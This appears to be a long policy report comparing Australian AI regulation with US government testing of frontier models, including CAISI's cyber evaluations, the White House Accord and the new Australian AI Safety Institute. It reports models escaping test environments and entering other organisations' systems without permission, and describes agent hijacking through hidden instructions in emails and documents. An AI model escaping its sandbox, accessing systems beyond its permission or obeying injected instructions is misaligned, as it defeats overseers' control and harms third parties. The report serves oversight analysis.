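The Productivity Commission's method has the same weakness. It asks agencies to start from particular uses of AI, but a model can have a dangerous capability before anyone uses it. The Commission's own report includes a precedent for doing more, the requirement that vehicle models meet Australian Design Rules before anyone can import them. The government imposed it because it judged that general laws could not deal well enough with design defects. A similar argument applies to frontier models, although they reach Australians over the internet, so customs officers can't stop them at a port as they can a car.

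### The dispute over autonomous agents

Agents create a different problem, because a court could consider the harm they cause but may struggle to decide who is responsible. An insurer might tell an agent to tidy up customer accounts, and the agent might cancel a policy that it mistook for a duplicate. The insurer set the goal, a software company built the agent and an American developer trained the model, but none of them chose to cancel the policy.

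Researchers at the ADM+S Centre argued in March 2026 that existing law still makes it very hard to assign liability when AI systems act semi-autonomously. They found that the government had not addressed the problem systematically, if at all, since they pointed it out in 2023.

The Productivity Commission accepted that liability was a difficulty. It listed open questions, such as whether the law might treat an AI model as a person's "agent" (someone whose acts can bind that person) and whether courts could establish causation when a model's workings are opaque. It thought the best answer would differ from one area of law to another, and that the guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others.

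Part of the disagreement is about what the guardrails were for. The Commission mostly judged them as an extra layer of regulation that might repeat existing law, while some of their defenders wanted them to make existing law enforceable. The defenders are more convincing on this point. A duty to keep records does not duplicate a ban on discrimination, and it could give the rejected job applicant the evidence she lacks. The Human Technology Institute, a research group at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed reviewing the priority areas of existing law while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission rejected doing both at once because nobody could design guardrails to fit with other laws before finding out where those laws fell short.

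The law on deepfakes is the best example for supporters of gap-by-gap reform. AI made fake sexual images easier and cheaper to make. In 2024 Parliament amended the Criminal Code so that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent clearly covers images created or altered with AI or any other technology. The amendment dealt with a specific harm without defining AI. It came after such images had spread online, and it targets people who share them. In April 2026 the government was still working on separate restrictions on "nudify" apps.

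Opponents of an AI Act also told Sakkal that local laws would do little because Australia has no major AI companies. Enforcing any Australian law against a foreign developer is difficult, but the same is true of the existing laws the government chose to rely on.

Husic called the gap-by-gap approach "Whac-A-Mole". A commentator for the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, described reliance on old legislation as "a structural gamble" because some risks span privacy, competition, employment and national security. The commentator also criticised Ayres for not discussing Australia's dependence on foreign models and safety standards.

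Ayres told ABC News that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an Act written in 2026 would be adequate in 2027, let alone 2030. This is a reasonable warning against writing technical details, such as a fixed computing threshold, into a statute, but it is less persuasive as a defence of older laws. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told the same programme that Australia's privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and had largely been drafted before the internet. The National AI Plan advertised the country's "robust privacy protections" to investors but also reported that the Attorney-General was modernising the Privacy Act.

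Gap-by-gap reform also requires someone to find the gaps. The government spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 drawing up a shortlist for a permanent expert advisory group and then scrapped the group, as Sadler (2026) reported in *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*. A spokesperson for Ayres told ABC News that the Institute would advise on gaps "if and as they emerge" and that the government would no longer rely solely on outside experts. The Institute gives ministers their own technical staff, but an independent group could have criticised the government more freely.

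### The April 2026 reply to the Senate

The Australian Government gave its formal defence on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the Senate committee recommended an AI Act. It grouped its answers by theme and covered seven of the committee's thirteen final recommendations in a single part on safety and regulation. It did not say whether it accepted or rejected the Act, and it did not mention the guardrails.

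The government argued that Australia already had strong protections and that regulation would keep pace with the technology. It listed the laws that apply across the economy: privacy, administrative law, online safety, corporations law, intellectual property, workplace law, competition and consumer law, and anti-discrimination law. It also cited changes it had made or promised, including the deepfake offences, a digital duty of care for online platforms, privacy reform, and reviews of health care and medical software.

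The list is a substantial answer to worries about everyday harms, although several items were still promises. The government offered less on frontier models in its reply. It described the testing and monitoring the Institute would do and said it was considering where the country would need further action.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

The government was more willing to make rules for its own use of AI. On 12 November 2025 it released an AI Plan for the Australian Public Service, which promised every public servant training in generative AI and secure access to the tools. Each agency would appoint a Chief AI Officer to promote the tools, and the government would track and report on their use. The government would also spend a further $166.4 million over three years to expand GovAI, its platform for hosting AI, and to fund an assistant called GovAI Chat, according to the Department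 of Finance (2026).

The plan mainly aims to increase the use of AI, and a Chief AI Officer whose job is to drive adoption may not be the best person to question it. Agencies were slow to appoint these officers. By 22 May 2026, only 37 of the 104 agencies with a 30 June deadline had reported an appointment.

Controls on government use of AI come mostly from the Digital Transformation Agency's policy on responsible AI, which requires agencies to publish transparency statements about their use of the technology. The Australian Electoral Commission's statement, for instance, explains where it does and does not use AI to run elections. Readers can learn from these statements that an agency uses AI, but not necessarily whether AI affected a decision about them. The ADM+S Centre counted at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory state and federal policies on AI in government. Developers of frontier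 models had no comparable set of Australian rules.

The most important legal change covers businesses as well as government agencies. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to the Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information used in them. If the retailer in the hiring example is subject to the Act and lets software reject applicants, it should disclose this in its policy, but the policy won't explain why the software rejected a particular applicant.

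For government services, the Attorney-General's Department is also designing a common legal framework for automated decisions. It is responding to the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand unlawful debts from welfare recipients. Robodebt simply averaged people's incomes, so a law limited to AI might not have covered it, and the department has made the new framework technology-neutral. In April 2026 the Australian Government was still considering a further 2022 proposal to let people ask for meaningful information about how an organisation had made an automated decision about them.

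## 2023 to 2026: how the United States government tests frontier models

When Australia adopted its National AI Plan in December 2025, none of its regulators was responsible for examining frontier models before release. In the United States, a small office within NIST was already doing this under agreements with the developers.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Companies had no legal duty to cooperate with it. Fifteen of them had made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden that year, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed in 2024 to let the office evaluate their models.

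In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The testing changed little, and CAISI still looked mainly for models that could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons.

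The bigger change concerned China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put CAISI in charge of national security assessments of AI models. It also told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the findings where appropriate, as the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) recalled in a letter to Lutnick. That year, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI then examined Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

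CAISI can download many Chinese models and test them without the developer's help. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the company's consent.

### How a model reaches the testers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Action Plan and Lutnick's directions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Five companies now took part, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among them, although Tom's Hardware described the five as all the major American frontier developers.

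DeepLearning.AI's article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the government did not disclose the details of the agreements, so outsiders can't check how early a company has to hand over a model or whether it later sells the same version. NIST's announcement does explain the general procedure.

Developers give CAISI access to models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model could do if a criminal found a way past its refusals. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores badly on a hacking test even if it could write one.

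Models tested with "reduced" safeguards may still have some in place. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared American models with a Chinese one. The testers switched off the safeguards around the American models, such as separate filters that block certain subjects, but kept the refusals that the developers had trained into the models themselves. The scores may therefore understate what somebody could do with stolen weights, because a thief could try to remove those refusals too.

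CAISI's staff then run their tests, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies, and the agreements allow them to work in classified settings. Classified settings matter most for tests of weapons knowledge. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, testers must compare its replies with correct answers that no government would want to publish.

The other agencies give their feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI convenes the taskforce, whose members are experts from across the government. The developer learns what the testers found and can improve its product, but NIST describes no requirement that it wait for the results or fix a flaw. CAISI may also test the model again after its release.

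According to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's agreement covered assessments of safeguards as well as tests of its frontier models. She also said Microsoft had made a similar agreement with Britain's AISI.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that had not yet been released. NIST did not break this total down by company or by whether the tests came before or after release, so it doesn't show how many releases the government examined in advance.

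### A worked example: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. NIST updated the assessment on 12 August. CAISI and AISI ran only some of their usual tests because of the model's hosting arrangements.

One of them was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The testers check for 16 achievements of increasing severity. The early ones include crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. A model's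 score is the share of all available achievements that it reaches.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that a month earlier had been the most cyber-capable with downloadable weights, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

The second test was The Last Ones, the British cyber range with a 32-step attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. CAISI and AISI concluded that it could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks if directed to and given initial access.

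The gap to the leading models, zero out of 41 against an average of 20, is far too large to be luck. The single complete attack on the range, in ten attempts, is much less informative. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent.

The lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench should also be treated with caution. CAISI had earlier reported a score of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on that benchmark, and the joint assessment reported 24 per cent without explaining the change. Since a model's score can move by nearly three points between two reports from the same office, a two-point lead might not be meaningful, though an eight-point lead is.

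The benchmark also covers only one piece of software and gives the model the patch, which points to the flaw. It therefore measures how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack, and a model that did badly might still be good at finding new flaws or tricking employees. The range's designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real company's network would not have.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes its methods in more detail and names the American models used for comparison. The table shows ExploitBench and two tests that CAISI developed. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

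| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |

To combine such results into one number, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

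σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties together, so it can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. On its published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. If the weaker model solves a task 10 per cent of the time, the stronger one would solve it about 53 per cent of the time.

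By this method, GLM-5.2's overall capability in June 2026 was similar to that of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026. A minister can use the resulting estimate that China's best downloadable model was four to six months behind. But the method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, and the table shows that this assumption can fail, since Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but behind it on the puzzles. The joint assessment's overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 is even less certain because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

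CAISI takes some care to make its comparisons fair. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it committed to a set of benchmarks so that it could not pick ones that suited a conclusion. DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro was competitive with frontier American models, but the model did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had left out, including PortBench. Developers choose which scores to advertise, which is probably the best argument for having government testers.

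These evaluations hardly measure whether a model does dangerous things that nobody asked for. CAISI does test whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in its emails, calendar or documents. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack of this kind, but it was hijacked sooner than American models when CAISI used software to search for new attacks. That test, however, only covers cases where somebody is attacking the agent. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from an outside researcher's testing environment in August and reached the open internet. The joint assessment had tested what the model could do under instruction, so its scores would not have predicted that escape.

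### NIST's voluntary standards

CAISI also helps write the methods that companies and testers use. NIST's best-known document in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, with which Australia aligned its Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The framework has four functions. An organisation *governs* by deciding who is responsible for AI risks, *maps* how people will use a system and whom it might affect, *measures* the risks, and *manages* the ones that matter most. The framework sets no pass mark, and NIST does not check whether anyone follows it.

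NIST has since published narrower documents. In AI 800-3, it argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. For example, Kimi K3's ExploitBench score of 32 per cent is a fairly exact measure of how it did on those 41 flaws, but a much rougher estimate of how it would do on other flaws in other programs. A tester who doesn't say which of these the error bar refers to can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. AI 800-4 covers the practices and difficulties of monitoring systems after release. CAISI also asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark testing, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

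The AI Agent Standards Initiative is meant to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another's systems. A website that receives a request from an agent may have no reliable way to tell who sent it or what that person authorised. A common method for proving both would help the website decide whether to let the agent in, but would help less against an agent that tries to bypass the check.

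Government purchasing can give these standards some force. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. This gives companies that want federal contracts a commercial reason to meet the tests, although the agreement doesn't affect what they sell to anyone else. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, which could eventually make testing easier between organisations that don't want to share their data.

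### The June 2026 order and the halt to public reports

The unusual hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview led the Trump administration to consider a larger government role. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, runs classified benchmarks of hacking ability, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Officials use these benchmarks to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

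Developers can then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with selected partners, and work with officials to choose those partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, these provisions can't be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval. One advantage of this approach over a computing power threshold is that it is based directly on what a model can do. However, companies and foreign governments can't work out from public information which models are covered.

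NIST, the NSA and the Treasury were among the agencies that had 60 days to design the details (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not release the text, the tests or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

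The order weakened CAISI. Within about a week of the signing, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had already made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

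The halt was not complete, since reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out afterwards. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but includes a share value from 17 July, so CAISI was still working on it more than a month after the model's release. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either, although the Action Plan had called for such studies.

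CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Unlike CAISI's agreements, the accord includes Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft.

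The two-page text describes four layers of control inside each company:

1. Technical and operational controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to keep models from getting into other people's computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
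3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own check of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The line about getting into other systems is a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents.

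The accord therefore covers misaligned behaviour more directly than CAISI's published tests do. An outside auditor who can see a company's monitoring records may notice an agent breaking its instructions, which a benchmark of hacking skill won't reveal. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories did not agree on a single government-appointed auditor or a common method. Each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

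The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. He said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

The accord gave CAISI no authority. A company could perhaps cite a CAISI evaluation as part of its outside checks, but CAISI mostly measures what a model can do, while the auditor has to judge whether the company's controls work.

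In *Australia's AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, published by the Lowy Institute on 8 October, Vikas Kumar wrote that the accord's effectiveness was untested and that Australia should not simply imitate the United States. He wanted the government to build up its own technical expertise so that it could evaluate new systems as they appeared. That advice makes sense because, under the accord's terms, a foreign government can see only what the companies decide to share.

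### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members named were Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. None of them runs a testing body. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumer and public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

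The group's main task with a deadline is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, due within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. Clayton said it would review current law and consider what Congress might do. He expected oversight to develop through discussion, and compared it with the risk models that banks had worked out with financial regulators.

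Clayton's comparison could support a stricter system than the present one. Banks helped develop the models, but American financial regulators can examine a bank without its consent and penalise it. CAISI has neither power over AI developers.

By early November the office had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two anonymous former government officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article does not identify that office as the Super Intelligence Force. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that AI companies disliked, while others thought that closer contact with the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money.

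Both outcomes are possible, but the events of June better support the critics. By then, officials had stopped reports and removed an announcement while CAISI was formally under the Commerce Department. The Associated Press also reported that the office had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader.

### Who can stop a release

CAISI can test models quickly. It assessed Kimi K3 in a week and tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, the DeepSeek results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. A larger testing staff would not have shortened that delay.

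Developers also seem to trust CAISI. They give it unreleased models with weakened safeguards, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the office's role. OpenAI's support is partly self-interested, because security agencies would probably have more say if CAISI lost that role. AI analysts told the Hindustan Times that the June order could complicate release plans if companies came to worry that security officials would judge their models risky and slow them down.

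Whether the tests make models safer is harder to establish. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings privately or in classified form, which outsiders can't assess. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan. It estimated that AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

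In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June, soon after the release, it took both models offline to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them, as the Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department issued the order under its power over exports. The order applied even to foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States, and the company blocked all users to be sure of complying.

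CAISI belongs to the same department and appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown. Yet Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get round the models' safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

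The American government can therefore interrupt a release, but its test results don't trigger an interruption, and no published rule sets the conditions for one. Bills in Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by December 2026.

For Australia, the use of export controls matters as much as the lack of a rule, because export controls restrict foreigners first. When the Commerce Department began to relax the June order, the first customers to get Mythos 5 back were about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Australian users of Fable 5 had to wait until the department lifted the controls altogether.

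## November 2025 to June 2026: the Australian AI Safety Institute and its agreements

On 25 November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan came out, Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute, a testing body similar in purpose to CAISI and Britain's AISI. It has much less money than they do and no published promise of early access to any company's models.

### A branch of the industry department

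The fullest description of the Institute's design is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings later released under freedom of information law. The Institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. Its staff are public servants who follow the usual rules on security and conflicts of interest. In February 2026 officials told ministers that it was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had "no statutory powers", so it can't compel developers to cooperate.

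On its website, the Australian AI Safety Institute lists three goals. It aims to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to emerging risks, and to shape the safe development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. The department planned four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows developments in AI and watches for dangerous capabilities and harms to the public.
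- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and researches how they fail.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from public bodies and tracks whether regulators have acted on the risks they know about.

Only one of the four involves testing models. Charlton said in July that the government was building "a national testing capability" and not a think tank, but on this plan the Institute would coordinate as much as it tests. Coordination is needed because the National AI Plan left each regulator to deal with AI in its own field, and a risk can fall between two regulators. The Institute can point this out, but it can't instruct either of them.

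The department also decided that the Institute would not offer a public advisory service. The National AI Centre passes the Institute's findings on to businesses and the public as guidance.

No law protects the Institute's independence, so ministers or senior officials could stop it from publishing a finding, as officials in Washington stopped CAISI in June 2026. Ayres told a Senate committee that month that he had "no apprehensions" about the department's capacity to give him frank and fearless advice, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. He also noted that the British and Canadian institutes belong to government departments. His assurance addresses concerns about private advice to the minister, but leaves open whether the public would see a finding that embarrassed the government or a company investing in Australia.

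### Opening date and staff

In November 2025 officials expected the Institute to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. Publicly, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised only to establish it in the first half of 2026. Two sources told ABC News that the Institute's head, Kate Conroy, started in May. She was its first confirmed member, and the department said only that the Institute would be "operational soon". In mid-July Charlton said that the Institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations". It therefore probably opened in June or early July, around two months behind the internal target.

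Conroy is a philosopher and Air Force reservist who had written rules on AI risk for the Queensland government and co-authored a framework for government use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. She kept her role as the Air Force's lead on responsible AI. ABC News described her as an ethics specialist rather than a conventional technical one. But her first degree specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics, according to *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, a speaker biography from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, and that subject is useful for judging how much a test score proves.

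The Institute advertised for a head of research and testing to design methods for assessing frontier models and lead Australia's technical work with other countries (*Head of AI Safety Research and Testing*). Charlton said that Professor Paul Salmon would join in July to lead safety science research, and that other staff had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind. He did not say how many people worked at the Institute.

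### How far A$29.9 million goes

The government gave the Institute A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the financial year that ended in June 2026. That leaves an average of A$8.8 million for each of the next three years. According to the briefings to ministers, permanent funding from 2029–30 would be A$7.9 million a year, so the budget would fall slightly even before inflation.

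The table compares this with other testing bodies. The figures for Britain and Canada come from Dudley-Nicholson, and the figure for Singapore comes from Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). Transformer estimated the CAISI figure.

| Testing body | Funding | Rough yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million |
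| Canadian AI Safety Institute | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | A$11 million a year | A$11 million |
| CAISI | US$15 million in 2026 | A$20 million to A$23 million |
| Britain's AISI | A$120 million a year | A$120 million |

CAISI therefore has only about three times the Institute's funding, while AISI has 16 times the Institute's. CAISI can also call on experts from other agencies through its taskforce, and its budget does not include them.

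Running a test is often cheap. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy attempts, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. But designing a realistic network for the model to attack and interpreting the results require skilled staff. If a specialist cost A$250,000 a year including overheads, A$8.8 million would pay for 35 people, with almost nothing left for computers. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the Institute's big challenge was to provide meaningful advice with its level of funding.

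Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, argued that Britain's larger budget had gained it early access to Anthropic's Mythos and other models. She is partly right, since a developer has more reason to share a model with testers who can find flaws that its own staff missed. But funding doesn't guarantee access. In September 2026 Britain's AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 (reported in The Indian Express).

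With so little money, the Institute also has to choose its subjects. Some experts wanted it to concentrate on frontier models, and others on present harms such as scams, discrimination and privacy breaches. Weatherall reported that Conroy told the AI Safety Forum the Institute would work on both, and that there was strong support at the event for a significantly larger budget.

### The first research projects

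Charlton described two projects in July. In one, the Institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit research group, are studying what happens when AI agents interact. For example, a criminal might send a false invoice to a supplier's agent, which passes it to a retailer's agent, which pays because the invoice came from a trusted supplier. Each agent may have worked as its owner intended, so testing either one alone could miss the problem. The researchers are developing a framework to describe such risks, including how false information and malicious instructions spread through a network of agents.

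CSIRO leads the other project, with support from the Institute and British partners. The project is about alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and covers how humans can supervise and check very capable systems at scale. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

Both projects suit a small institute because researchers can do much of the work with commercially available models. They also differ from CAISI's published evaluations, which mostly measure what one model can do on its own.

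Charlton did not name the frontier models the Institute was testing or give any results. The Institute does not appear to have published its own evaluation of any particular model, and the joint tests listed on its website took place before it existed.

### The Anthropic memorandum

Ayres and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2026. The full text is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). One of its four sections of commitments covers safety.

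| Subject | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and risks | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the Institute, to build a shared understanding of AI capabilities, opportunities and risks that matter for safety and national security |
| University research | Anthropic will explore work with Australian universities and research institutions, including on AI safety, and a larger presence in the country |
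| Economic data | The two sides will use Anthropic's Economic Index, its study of how people use its Claude models, to examine effects on productivity and society, especially in natural resources, agriculture, health care and finance |
| Energy and data centres | Anthropic will follow the government's expectations for data centres, and the two sides will forecast what infrastructure AI will need |
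| Industry and public services | Anthropic will support start-ups and training, and the two sides will look for ways to help public servants use AI |

Anthropic described the agreement in stronger terms on its website, saying it would share its findings on model capabilities and risks with the Institute and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It also announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions to use Claude in diagnosing and treating disease and in computer science education and research. The signed text does not mention joint evaluations. "Technical exchanges" could include them, but a few meetings a year would also qualify. Anthropic's reputation would suffer somewhat if it ignored its public promise, but it would not have broken any clause of the agreement.

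The memorandum does not cover access to models before release or to versions with weaker safeguards, both of which CAISI gets under its own agreements. It also does not require Anthropic to tell the government when a model misbehaves, to hand over findings by a deadline or to let the Institute publish what it learns. It has no legal effect and does not commit either side to any future arrangement.

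The economic data is also limited because it comes from an index of how people use Claude. The index doesn't cover how Australians use other companies' models, and Anthropic controls what goes into it.

The US agreement with the same company began with a different purpose. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced it in 2024 as an agreement on "AI safety research, testing and evaluation". Australia titled its memorandum a collaboration on "AI opportunities", and most of the commitments concern investment, energy and skills.

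### Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

Microsoft signed the closest equivalent on 23 April. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) contains more detailed safety commitments than Anthropic's agreement. Microsoft agreed to research exchanges with the Institute on frontier AI, including "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities". It also intends to work with the Institute on overreliance on AI and emotional dependence on companion chatbots, and to keep working with ASD on cyber security.

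Microsoft offered to discuss evaluation methods with the Australian government but did not offer to provide models. Less than two weeks later, the US government's CAISI announced that Microsoft would let it test the company's frontier models.

These memoranda belong to a wider programme in which any leading AI company can approach the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *About the arrangements* describes the programme's purpose as "signalling intent" and building relationships with industry. The arrangements are not legally binding and give companies no advantage when they bid for government contracts. Withholding that advantage protects the government from accusations that it favoured companies in return for safety commitments, but it also removes something the government could have offered in return for access to models.

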